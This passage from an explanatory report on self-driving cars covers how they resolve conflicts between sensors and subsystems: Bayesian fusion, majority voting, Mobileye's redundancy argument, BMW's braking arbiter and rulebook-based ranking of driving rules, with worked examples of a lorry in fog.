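It would also need a fast and accurate simulator. *VFSI* (Chauhan and Gilpin, 2025) tested SceneDiffuser++, a simulator that uses a model trained on recorded traffic, and found that about half of its trajectories were physically invalid. Vehicles collided, left the road or appeared inside buildings.

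Their remedy was to add hand-written constraints while the simulator generates traffic, without retraining it. When two vehicles are $d$ metres apart, and $d$ is less than 2, the program applies this penalty:

$$\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The penalty is 0.25 at one metre and 2.25 at half a metre. A second penalty applies to speeds above 30 metres per second. The program weights the second penalty, adds it to the first, and repeatedly adjusts the trajectories to reduce the total. Because it sums the penalties rather than ranking them strictly, the program discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out.

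Across 200 urban scenarios, the collision rate fell from 24.6% to 8.1%, and the share of valid trajectories rose from 50.3% to 94.2%. The simulated vehicles also stayed closer to the real vehicles' paths, with the average error falling from 1.34 metres to 1.21. These results are good evidence that a few explicit rules can improve a learned system.

Chauhan and Gilpin designed VFSI to produce traffic for testing, though, and some of their results raise doubts about using it as a tie-breaker. With 32 road users, a simulation took 94 milliseconds, so the four needed for the lawnmower would take nearly 0.4 seconds if the car ran them one after another. With 128 road users, a single simulation took about that long. Violations of the motion limits rose to 15.2% when vehicles had to avoid a sudden obstacle, which is when a car would most need the tie-breaker. The collision penalty is also a problem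 because it pushes vehicles apart, and a simulator used to predict crashes has to allow them.

### Who sets the priorities

Gilpin lists the hand-written priorities among ADE's limitations. Choosing them was easy for the thesis, Gilpin writes, because the only concern was the safety of the person in the car. It gets harder when the car must also decide which things outside it deserve priority. Gilpin compares this to the trolley problem, the puzzle of whom to save when someone will be harmed either way. Engineers would also have to build new monitors to use ADE on a different machine.

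Gilpin suggests in the thesis that a future version might learn its priorities from experience, with human feedback. These priorities could vary between passengers, since one might care most about comfort and another about a smooth route or few interruptions. Gilpin also suggests that the priorities could be learned from the explanations that the subsystems' monitors produce, and in the conference paper suggests learning the rules underlying the priorities as well.

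Learning the rules may matter more for safety than learning the order of the goals. Reordering the four goals could not make the car treat the fire engine as a threat or allow it to brake, because those faults are in the definitions of a threat and of steady driving. Passengers could easily report that a stop was too harsh, but to correct the definition of a threat, someone would have to notice that the car had overlooked a danger, preferably before a collision. Gilpin's rule-learning experiment, with a small robot car, dealt with the sequence of traffic-light colours and did not change the priorities.

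Gilpin has since moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz, where the group's work on cars has mostly been on other topics. AIEA Lab's *Publications*, the group's list, includes a 2022 framework for generating dangerous scenes, which could help with the shortage of error data. It also includes 2023 work on anticipatory thinking, which a driver needs to expect a pedestrian behind a truck.

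Also in 2023, Ortiz, Gilpin and Cardenas extracted rules from driving manuals, wrote them in a formal language and published them online (*Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*). They wanted to detect attacks on self-driving cars by looking for behaviour that breaks common-sense rules. Their method could save engineers some work in writing rules for a monitor, but ranking the car's goals is a separate task.

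*Frame-Based Scenes Understanding* (Liu and Gilpin, 2025) uses structured representations for perception in self-driving cars. According to AIEA Lab, Gilpin's current research uses generative models to stress-test explanations.

No title on the lab's list (through October 2025) or on Gilpin's own list of works (as of September 2026) mentions a version of ADE that learns its priorities or a passenger's preferences. The closest title is *A Knowledge Driven Approach to Adaptive Assistance Using Preference Reasoning and Explanation*, which mentions assistance but not driving.

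## What other designs settle disagreement between subsystems?

Suppose a car is doing 45 mph in fog when its radar reports a lorry stopped in the lane ahead, but its camera system and lidar report an empty road. The fog may be hiding a real lorry from the camera system and lidar, or the radar may have picked up a harmless metal object such as a sign. The safety rule in Gilpin's synthesizer counts only moving objects as threats, so it would provide no basis for favouring the radar's report.

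Engineers have several other ways to settle disagreements between subsystems. Most are simpler than a priority hierarchy, and some are already in cars on the road.

### Weighing reports by their uncertainty

When two sensors measure the same quantity, the usual method is to average their measurements and give the more precise sensor more weight. Suppose radar puts a lorry $x_1$ metres away and a camera system puts it $x_2$ metres away, with typical errors of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average is:

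$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

If radar estimates a distance at 50 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and the camera system estimates it at 60 metres with a typical error of 5 metres, radar gets 25 times the weight. The car then uses the combined estimate of 50.4 metres instead of choosing between the two.

In the fog, though, the sensors disagree about whether there is a lorry at all, so averaging "50 metres away" and "nothing there" makes no sense. The car can instead combine probabilities using Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that a lorry has stopped at such a place. For each sensor report, it multiplies those odds by how likely the report is if the lorry is real, divided by how likely it is if the road is clear.

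Suppose each sensor normally misses one lorry in 1,000 and reports one that isn't there on one clear road in 1,000. The radar's report of a lorry then multiplies the odds that one is there by 999, and each "clear" report from the other two sensors divides them by 999. If a lorry blocks the lane at such a place one time in 10,000, the chance that one is there after all three reports is about one in ten million, so the car should drive on.

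Now suppose that in fog the camera system and the lidar each miss 30% of lorries. Each "clear" report divides the odds of a lorry by only 3.3, and the chance of a lorry is about 0.9%. That is above the 0.1% threshold from the lawnmower example, where a collision was 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, so the car should brake.

The same three reports lead to opposite decisions, depending on how reliable each sensor is in the current weather. The method therefore suits this conflict better than any fixed order of trust, but a car that used its fair-weather reliability figures in fog would drive into the lorry. The calculation also assumes that the camera system and the lidar miss lorries independently in fog. Fog thick enough to make one miss a lorry will probably make the other miss it too, so the second "clear" report is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

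### Counting votes

A simpler approach is to have each sensor's software report whether it detects danger, and to fix in advance how many sensors must detect it before the car brakes. The most cautious rule is to brake if any one sensor detects danger. In the fog, the car would stop for the lorry, but it would also stop for every false detection. With three sensors, this rule triples unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, notes on a 2025 talk by the head of the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

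The opposite rule is to brake only if all the sensors agree, which nearly eliminates phantoms but makes the car only as alert as its least reliable sensor. A majority vote lies between the two. With three detectors that each err with probability $p$, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Each detector in the table below misses one danger in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one safe situation in 1,000. The table gives missed dangers per million dangers and false alarms per million safe situations.

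| The car brakes if danger is detected by | Misses | False alarms | Misses with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 | 1,999 | 100 |
| Both of two | 1,999 | 1 | 1,900 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 | 280 |

With two sensors, the car can nearly eliminate one type of error only by doubling the other. A third sensor reduces both. If the car makes one independent check every second, one trusted sensor would cause a needless stop every 17 minutes, "either of two" would cause one every 8 minutes, and "two of three" would cause one about every 93 hours.

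These figures hold only if the detectors' errors are independent. The last column shows a case where 1% of dangers arise in fog, each detector misses one in ten of those, and none misses any in clear weather. Each detector still misses one danger in 1,000 overall, so testing them one at a time would reveal no difference. But because their misses cluster in the fog, "two of three" misses 280 dangers per million instead of 3. If all three detectors missed exactly the same dangers, the figure would be 1,000, the same as for a single detector.

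In the lorry example, the majority reports a clear road. If the lorry is real, the car hits it.

### The case for three independent systems

The best-known argument for voting in self-driving cars came from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017) estimated that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. They thought society would expect machines to be 1,000 times safer, with one per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate through test driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles.

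They proposed building three subsystems on different technologies and having the car treat a situation as safe if at least two of them do. They didn't assume that the errors were fully independent. Instead, they assumed that any two subsystems fail together at most $c$ times as often as independent ones would. If each misses a danger with probability at most $p$, the chance that the majority misses it is at most:

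$$3cp^2$$

The same limit applies to false alarms, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "ghosts", so the chance of either error is at most $6cp^2$. With $c = 1$, getting that chance down to one in a billion requires each subsystem to fail less than about once in 77,000 hours. The researchers therefore concluded that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough, instead of a billion, with each subsystem tested separately.

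The argument's weak point is $c$. In the fog example above, $c$ is 100 because two detectors miss the same danger in 100 cases per million instead of one, so each subsystem would have to be ten times as reliable to reach the same target. Testing each subsystem separately can't establish $c$. Engineers would have to count how often two subsystems fail together, which is so rare that counting could take nearly as much driving as the argument was meant to avoid.

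Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defended the assumption by considering how each sensor fails. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expected it to make cameras miss real objects and lidar detect ones that aren't there, because lidar pulses bounce off droplets. Many false detections would also make the car drive slowly, so even a needless emergency stop would do little harm.

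This is a reasonable account of ghosts, but fog also weakens lidar's pulses, so lidar can miss a lorry that the same fog hides from a camera. The defence therefore covers only some of the ways fog can cause a crash.

BMW used a similar calculation for its first car that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, illustrate it with three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 test encounters. Since a perfect score on 1,000 trials doesn't prove that a sensor is perfect, they estimate the failure rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. For a two-of-three vote, this gives a failure rate of about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole car as a single unit would take about 100 times as much data to support the same figure.

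Those numbers are invented to explain the method, and they again assume independence. In their fuller method, Werling and colleagues trace shared causes explicitly. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which the car detects obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long stopping distances. Treating the two as unrelated would underestimate the risk. They also recommend keeping even a weak influence in the model if it affects several sensors at once. In extreme weather, the car asks the driver to take over or carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre instead of relying on the vote.

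### When the question isn't yes or no

A majority vote needs a question with two answers. If one system outputs "turn left", another "turn right" and a third "go straight on", there is no majority. The same problem arises when three systems estimate where the lane runs and produce three slightly different curves.

Mobileye's later design, Primary-Guardian-Fallback, extends voting to such cases. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 slide deck by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes its three parts. The primary system proposes an answer, such as the position of the lane. The guardian only checks whether that answer is valid. If it isn't, the car instead uses the answer from a third system, the fallback.

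Suppose each part fails independently with probability $\epsilon$. The car then goes wrong in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two failures, and the probabilities add up to $3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3$, the same as for a two-of-three vote. Mobileye makes the same comparison for braking, with a camera as primary, radar as guardian and lidar as fallback. The car follows the camera and radar when they agree, and otherwise follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them.

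The camera and the radar disagree about the lorry in the fog, so the car follows the lidar and drives on. This design handles more kinds of question than a vote does, but it depends just as much on independence.

### Emergency braking first

A car can rank the commands its subsystems issue instead of choosing between their conflicting reports. Emergency braking usually ranks above ordinary driving. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because Volvo's brake module had no such ranking between its own commands and Uber's.

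BMW's design combines the ranking with a vote. Werling and colleagues describe a simplified version in which a "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving. Three safety channels, one each for radar, camera and lidar, separately track objects and check whether the car is keeping a safe distance for its speed. If at least two safety channels request emergency braking and the comfort channel hasn't responded strongly enough, an arbiter hands control to the emergency brake.

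Their example is a vehicle stopped partly across the lane, which comes into view when the car in front steers around it. They set the acceptable chance of failure at one in two million. No company could stage that scenario often enough to test whether the whole system meets that target, so they split the task between three channels, each of which can be much less reliable.

The ranking lets the emergency system be simple, because it never has to produce a pleasant ride. It also means the comfort channel is never the last defence against a crash. But a false request for emergency braking would override ordinary driving just as easily as a true one, so BMW requires two channels to agree first. In the fog, only the radar channel would request braking, so the arbiter would do nothing, and the car's best protection would be its separate response to bad weather.

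### A simple checker for a complex planner

Another common design pairs a complex planner with a simple checking program that can overrule it. The checker only needs to recognise a dangerous plan and have something safer to replace it with, so it doesn't need to drive well.

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) trained a planner on 300 hours of expert driving and added a rule-based layer to check its decisions. The layer reduced the planner's collisions by 95%, and the combined system drove a real car in downtown San Francisco. This is strong evidence that a few rules can catch many of a learned planner's mistakes.

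A checker can't catch a mistake in information that it shares with the planner. If both rely on a camera system that hasn't detected a lorry, both will accept a plan to drive on. A checker with its own radar can veto the plan, but the car then stops whenever either the planner or the checker finds danger. This "either of two" rule doubles the false alarms. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of these architectures, lists sensitivity to false alarms as a weakness of a checker with its own model of the surroundings. Combining the checker's picture of free space with the planner's reduces that sensitivity but may make the two less independent.

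*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) puts numbers on a similar trade-off for a learned system backed by a safety layer. In the worst case it considers, all the inputs to the learned system are faulty. With the learned system alone, the car fails with probability $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities of two separate failures. A strictly separate safety layer removes the second and leaves $f_1$. In a more cooperative design, the probability is:

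$$f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$$

If every $f$ is one in 1,000, the failure rate falls from 1,999 per million to 1,000 with the separate layer and 1,001 with the cooperative one. The cooperative design does almost as well here, but neither design reduces $f_1$.

The checker also needs to be simple enough for engineers to trust, which is difficult if it has to interpret images itself. *Certified Control* argues that the classic checker is therefore insufficient for self-driving cars. In its design, the main controller must supply evidence that its plan is safe, and the checker only verifies that evidence. The paper tests this design on obstacle detection with lidar and lane following with a camera, in simulation and on a small racing car.

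### Removing the odd one out

A car can also exclude a subsystem whose output differs too much from the others'. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several learned perception models run in parallel, and a voter drops any model that deviates significantly before the car combines the remaining outputs. A separate path based on fixed rules takes over if the learned path can't be trusted.

Excluding a component works well when it is the only broken one. A model that suddenly starts detecting a pedestrian in every frame would distort the combined result if it were kept, and the system loses little by excluding it if the other components still work.

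In the fog, the method would exclude the radar because it disagrees with the other two sensors, even though it is the only one that may have detected the lorry. Excluding a sensor is also more drastic than outvoting it, since an outvoted sensor can still win the next vote. Before excluding the radar, the car should check whether fog could explain why the other two agree.

### One kind of sensor or several?

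Tesla avoids conflicts between sensor types by relying on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because, when they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear which should take priority. He added that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

Waymo has drawn the opposite conclusion and still combines cameras, lidar and radar to raise confidence in what they detect.

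Mobileye also wants several types of sensor, but it gives cameras the main role. It built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, then combined the two systems. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* distinguishes this design from complementary sensors, which each supply different information and can't replace each other. Mobileye claims that the combined system's chance of missing an object is the product of each system's chance of missing it. That is true only if the misses are independent and the car acts on a warning from either system, which means it also acts on false alarms from both.

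Musk's objection is partly right, because an extra sensor can make a car worse if the rule for combining sensors is poor. Suppose a camera system gives a false alarm one time in 1,000 and a radar one time in 100. A car that brakes for either will make about eleven times as many needless stops as it would with the camera alone.

But removing the radar ends the disagreement without correcting the error. If the camera system has missed the lorry, the car now has no radar reading to reveal the mistake. A camera-only car could recognise that visibility is poor and slow down, as a careful human driver would, though that protects it only against errors it can anticipate. If the rule for combining sensor readings is good enough, an extra sensor can't make the car's decisions worse on average, because the software can ignore an unreliable sensor. The dispute is about whether engineers can build such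 a rule, and whether the extra sensor's benefit justifies its price.

Mobileye, which competes with Waymo and Tesla, considers Waymo's approach accurate but too expensive to spread widely, and Tesla's affordable but less likely to go long enough between failures. By Mobileye's account, the two companies' software also differs. Tesla uses one network to go from camera images to driving, while Waymo combines separate components, so comparing their crash records wouldn't show the effect of the sensors alone. A fair test would run the same software design with and without lidar and radar, on the same roads and in the same weather.

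### Putting the law first

Unlike the designs described so far, *DriveMCP* (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) ranks its goals explicitly, in a system that advises a human driver. Legal compliance has the highest priority. Safety and road grip then adjust the recommendation, usually to a speed below the legal limit, and a fault in the car can lower that speed further.

One system that advises a human driver uses DriveLM, a model that interprets images and text, to read road signs from the camera. Separate programs look up the local traffic rules, estimate the grip from the weather, and read the car's fault codes. If the law permits 80 km/h but the road is too slippery for that speed, the system tells the driver the legal limit, the lower speed it recommends, and the reason. A driver can use both speeds as information, but a self-driving car would have to choose one.

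Nadiri and colleagues also rank the rules themselves in a fixed order of trust. If two texts conflict, the traffic code outranks the official table of signs, which outranks other guidance. If the answer is still unclear, the system applies the most cautious limit.

The law comes first in a limited sense. A speed limit is a maximum, so a driver can obey it and still slow down for safety, and the two goals rarely conflict. They would conflict if the only way to avoid the lorry were to cross a solid line, and strictly putting the law first would then be wrong. The simulated tests covered foreign signs, border crossings and changing speed limits, but did not include choices of that kind.

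DriveMCP can also intervene in the driving, but only if the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than a safe minimum:

$$d_{\min} = vt_r + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + d_0$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $t_r$ a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, $\mu$ the grip of the road, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $d_0$ a buffer of 2 metres. At 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, the minimum is 45 metres with a grip of 0.7 and 67 metres with a grip of 0.4.

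An unsafe gap isn't sufficient. The system also calculates a risk score $r$ and intervenes only if the benefit of acting exceeds the benefit of speaking by 0.2. With the published constants, that condition is:

$$(r - 0.6) - (0.6r - 0.05) > 0.2$$

This requires a risk score above 1.875, but the score can't exceed 1, so the system should never intervene. Nadiri and colleagues nevertheless report 1.8 interventions per 10 kilometres at this setting. Either the formula or the constants must differ from those in the program they tested.

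The simulation results are clearer for legal compliance. On routes that crossed a border, DriveLM alone had 0.9 traffic violations per 10 kilometres, and the full system had 0.2. When the researchers removed only the ability to look up traffic rules, the rate rose back to 0.9, so most of the improvement came from looking up the rules. They didn't test a different order of goals, so it's unclear whether ranking the law first contributed anything.

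Perception errors also had a large effect. When the system missed 30% of the speed-limit signs, violations rose from 0.2 to 0.8 per 10 kilometres. The law was still its top priority, but it often lacked the information needed to follow it. The lorry would cause a similar problem because DriveMCP finds vehicles in camera images and uses lidar to refine their positions. If it doesn't detect the lorry in the images, the part of the program that ranks goals may never receive any information about it.

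### Where a priority hierarchy helps

Mobileye argues for treating errors of perception and errors of driving policy separately. Whether a lorry is in the lane is a fact, but society has to judge how much risk a car may take to keep traffic moving. On that view, a priority hierarchy belongs in driving policy and should not affect which sensor the car relies on.

This is right about belief, since ranking safety first doesn't make the lorry more likely to be there. But a voting rule also determines when the car brakes, and the number of votes it requires reflects a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

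The best number can change with the weather. Suppose again that one situation in 10,000 is dangerous and that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. In clear weather each sensor misses one danger in 1,000, and in fog the camera system and lidar miss 30% while radar is unaffected. If false alarms stay at one in 1,000 per sensor, the total harm per million situations, measured in needless stops, is:

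| Rule | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if any one of three detects danger | 2,997 | 3,006 |
| Brake if two of three detect danger | 3 | 9,045 |

In clear weather, the majority vote is far better than acting on any one warning. In fog, it does three times as much harm, because the camera system and the lidar often outvote the radar. A car could switch between the two rules if it had an estimate of the relative harm of ignoring a real warning and acting on a false one, and an order of goals could help provide that estimate.

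A strict order wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't specify how much worse a collision is than a needless stop. If no number of needless stops can outweigh a collision, the car must act on any single warning. In clear weather, it would make about 3,000 needless stops per million situations to prevent 0.0003 collisions.

Gilpin's synthesizer similarly tends, in effect, to act on any one warning that is serious enough. If the lorry were crossing the road instead of standing still, the synthesizer could accept the radar's reading over those of the other two sensors. The radar's reasonableness monitor wouldn't reject a false detection of this kind, because a lorry crossing a road is plausible.

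A hierarchy has a clearer advantage when a warning conflicts with a plan, as the lidar warning did with the tactics subsystem's plan in Gilpin's Tempe example. Counting votes makes little sense in such cases, because a plan isn't evidence about the road. A checker can veto the plan, but someone still has to decide which dangers justify a veto and what the car should do instead.

An order of goals can also allow responses between driving on and an emergency stop. Slowing gently makes the ride only a little less comfortable and a little longer, so a warning from one sensor could be enough to justify it, while hard braking would require a second sensor to detect the same hazard. In the fog, the car would slow gently as soon as the radar detected the lorry. This would give the camera system and the lidar more time to detect it too, and if they did, the car would already be moving more slowly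 when it began to brake hard.

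## How can a car rank its goals when it cannot meet them all?

To choose between slowing gently, making an emergency stop and swerving, a car needs a measure of how far each option falls short of each goal. Gilpin's safety rule can't provide one, because it only classifies a situation as a pass or a fail.

A car can rank its goals with a rulebook, a format that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used in the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a priority order among them, and each rule has a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks it.

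### Rules and violation scores

Each rule is a function $r$ that assigns a trajectory $x$ a violation score $r(x)$. A score of zero means the trajectory follows the rule, and higher scores mean worse violations. The score can also depend on what other road users do, so a rule can cover collisions as well as the car's own movements.

For a speed limit of, say, 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess. If the score were just 0 for keeping the limit and 1 for breaking it, a car that had to break it briefly would have no reason to return below it quickly. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still brakes to soften it.

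Uber's braking rule in Tempe had the same flaw as a yes-or-no score, because it treated a slower impact as no better than a faster one. Under the kinetic-energy score, halving the impact speed would cut the violation by about three-quarters.

### Comparing two trajectories

Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ breaks less badly:

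$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

It is strictly better if, in addition, $y$ isn't at least as good as $x$.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the car's lane, too close for the car to stop, and the oncoming lane is empty. The rulebook has three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, stay off the double line, and drive smoothly. The table gives made-up scores for three trajectories.

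| Trajectory | Impact speed (m/s) | Time over the double line (s) | Time braking or steering harshly (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B: swerve, return quickly | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C: swerve, return gently | 0 | 4 | 1 |

B is worse than A on the double line and on smoothness, but it is better on collisions, which rank above both. Since A is not better on any rule ranked above collisions, B is strictly better than A, and so is C. B and C tie on collisions, but B is preferred because it is better on the double line.

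When every rule has its own place in the order, as here, the comparison works like alphabetical order. The order is strict, or lexicographic, because the planner uses a lower rule only if the options tie on all the higher ones.

### When two rules have no ranking

A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Suppose that collisions still come first, but nobody has decided between the double line and smoothness. B does better on the double line and C gives a smoother ride, but B's advantage no longer outweighs C's, nor does C's outweigh B's. The rulebook therefore leaves B and C unranked, and the planner may choose either one, though both still rank above A.

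Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage because a regulator can fix the few priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. If an engineer later ranks the double line above smoothness, B wins, and if the engineer ranks smoothness higher, C wins. Both remain better than A under either ranking.

An engineer can also give the two rules equal rank. That alone doesn't settle the choice, but it allows the engineer to combine them into one score, such as the seconds over the line plus $c$ times the seconds of harsh driving. B then scores $2 + 3c$ and C scores $4 + c$, so B has the lower score and wins if $c$ is below 1. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats a weighted sum as a rulebook whose rules all have equal rank, and a lexicographic order as a rulebook that ranks every rule above or below every other.

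Small changes in the order of priorities can greatly change how a car drives. When nuTonomy's research car had to pass a stationary vehicle, its planner produced a path across the lane boundary if clearance ranked above lane keeping. With the opposite order, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead of the car, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered the car into the other lane, where it had more room to brake before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit a vehicle coming the wrong way. The car avoided being at fault but had a harder impact, which few passengers would choose.

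### Relaxing the lowest rules first

A rulebook ranks trajectories, but a planner has to find them first. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, do this by relaxing rules from the bottom of the order upwards. They don't allow unranked pairs, so every rule belongs to a class of equally important rules, and the classes form a single strict order. The planner then works as follows:

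1. It looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule and respects the car's physical limits.
2. If there is none, it allows violations of the lowest class only.
3. If that fails, it relaxes the second-lowest class alone, and then the two lowest together.
4. It relaxes a higher class only after every combination of the classes below it has failed, and it stops at the first combination that works.

Three classes of rules give up to eight combinations, and twelve give up to 4,096. The order of the classes determines which rules the planner may break, but not how far. To decide how far, the planner minimises a weighted sum of squared violations, steering and acceleration effort, and distance from a reference path, so it trades off the relaxed rules by weight rather than by strict priority.

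One simulated street contained a parked car, a moving car and a pedestrian. No trajectory could keep both the required distances and the minimum speed, so the planner relaxed the minimum speed, which was the lowest-priority rule. The resulting trajectory violated that rule with a score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1 and satisfied all the other rules.

The same method can also judge a trajectory that someone else has produced by searching for a better one. A hand-drawn trajectory through the same street scored 0.682 on minimum speed, so it failed. Xiao and colleagues warn that this test might reject too many acceptable trajectories, because a trajectory would fail even if the alternative were only slightly better. They suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases.

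On a third street, a pedestrian had just got out of a car parked in the lane. The planner stopped behind the parked car because the rulebook ranked keeping to the lane above keeping up speed. Stopping was correct under the rulebook, but the researchers wanted the self-driving car to pass, so they relaxed the lane-keeping rule by hand, against their own ranking.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) suggests a better fix: a rule to reach the destination that ranks above lane keeping but below staying on the road and obeying the speed limit. If this rule scored every second of delay, a strict ranking would let the car drive any distance in the wrong lane to save one second. A yes-or-no rule about whether the car arrives would get it past the obstacle without that side effect.

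That paper also presents a version that plans as the car drives, using only what its sensors detect within 20 metres. Each planning step took about 0.9 seconds on a desktop computer, and a car at 45 mph travels 18 metres in that time. That was too slow for traffic, though the researchers expected faster software to help.

### A faster planner with tiered penalties

In July 2026, researchers at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, presented W-SQP, a planner that makes a new plan ten times a second (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*). The planner allows violations of all the rules from the start and penalizes each violation, instead of relaxing the rules one class at a time.

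The rules fall into four tiers. Avoiding collisions and staying on the road come first, followed by traffic rules and the route, then comfort, and finally the gap to other vehicles. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the amounts by which a plan breaks each tier at a given moment, the penalty is:

$$10^8 s_1^2 + 10^5 s_2^2 + 10^2 s_3^2 + s_4^2$$

The planner adds this up over the next three seconds, together with smaller penalties for effort and abrupt movement, and looks for the plan with the lowest total. Only the car's physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute.

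The median planning time was 28 milliseconds. Without a time limit, the slowest plan took 5.74 seconds. With a limit of 90 milliseconds, after which the planner used the best plan it had found, the slowest took 104 milliseconds.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested W-SQP in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. On 16 safety and traffic rules, it complied 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver's recorded trajectory and about 92% for each of two other planners. On some rules, W-SQP did worse than the human replay, by 2.9 percentage points for keeping off surfaces the car can't drive on, 2.3 points for speed limits and 2.1 points for staying on the road. These gaps were concentrated in the hardest scenes.

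The tiers improved compliance with the 16 rules. With them, the car's average compliance was 0.04 points below the human's. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight, the gap grew to 0.91 points. Raising every weight to $10^8$ widened it to 1.03 points, so the benefit came from the differences between the weights, not their size. The simulator supplied perfect information about the surroundings, so the test did not cover conflicts between sensors.

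W-SQP doesn't keep the order strict, as its designers acknowledge. Its collision rule sets a three-metre safety buffer around other road users. At a single moment, coming 17 centimetres inside that buffer carries the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 32 metres per second, or about 71 mph. This makes the order close to strict for any serious violation, but very small intrusions carry almost no penalty, so the planner will accept them for a modest gain elsewhere.

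### When can weights reproduce a strict order?

A weighted sum is attractive because the planner solves only one optimization problem. A strict order over four tiers requires solving five in sequence, one for each tier and one for the remaining performance goals. At W-SQP's median of 28 milliseconds per problem, that would take about 140 milliseconds, more than the 100 milliseconds available.

If violations are yes-or-no, suitable weights give exactly the same ranking as a strict order. Each rule gets a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, so three rules get weights of 4, 2 and 1. Breaking a rule with $k$ rules below it then costs $2^k$, while breaking all of those lower rules together costs:

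$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1$$

Breaking a rule always brings a larger penalty than breaking any combination of the rules below it. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) applies the same principle to rewards, with a base of 2.01 in one example, so that satisfying a rule gives a larger reward than satisfying all the rules below it.

The weights grow rapidly as rules are added. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in nuTonomy's cars but estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. The top rule would then need a weight of $2^{199}$, or about $8 \times 10^{59}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the lowest rules would be lost to rounding whenever the car broke a high-ranking one.

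Yes-or-no scores also discard useful information. In the double-line example, A breaks the collision and smoothness rules, for a total of 5, while B and C both break the double-line and smoothness rules, for a total of 3 each. These totals correctly rank A last but leave B and C tied.

With the graded scores from the table, the same weights give totals of 21 for A, 7 for B and 9 for C, which matches the strict order. If braking in lane reduced the impact from 5 metres per second to 1, A's total would fall to 5. The car would then choose the collision under the weighted sum, but would still choose B under the strict order.

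Larger weights only move the problem. Let the higher rule have weight $w_1$ and the lower rule $w_2$. One trajectory breaks only the higher rule, by a small amount $\epsilon$, and another breaks only the lower rule, by a large amount $M$. A strict order always prefers the second trajectory, but the weighted sum does so only if:

$$w_1\epsilon > w_2M, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{w_1}{w_2} > \frac{M}{\epsilon}$$

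If violations have no upper limit, $M$ can be large enough to break this condition, whatever the weights. Even if $M$ is limited, the condition can fail if $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. An engineer can avoid both problems by capping and rounding the scores. If impact speed is measured in steps of 0.1 metres per second and time over the line counts only up to 60 seconds, the condition holds when the weight on impact speed is more than 600 times the weight on time over the line.

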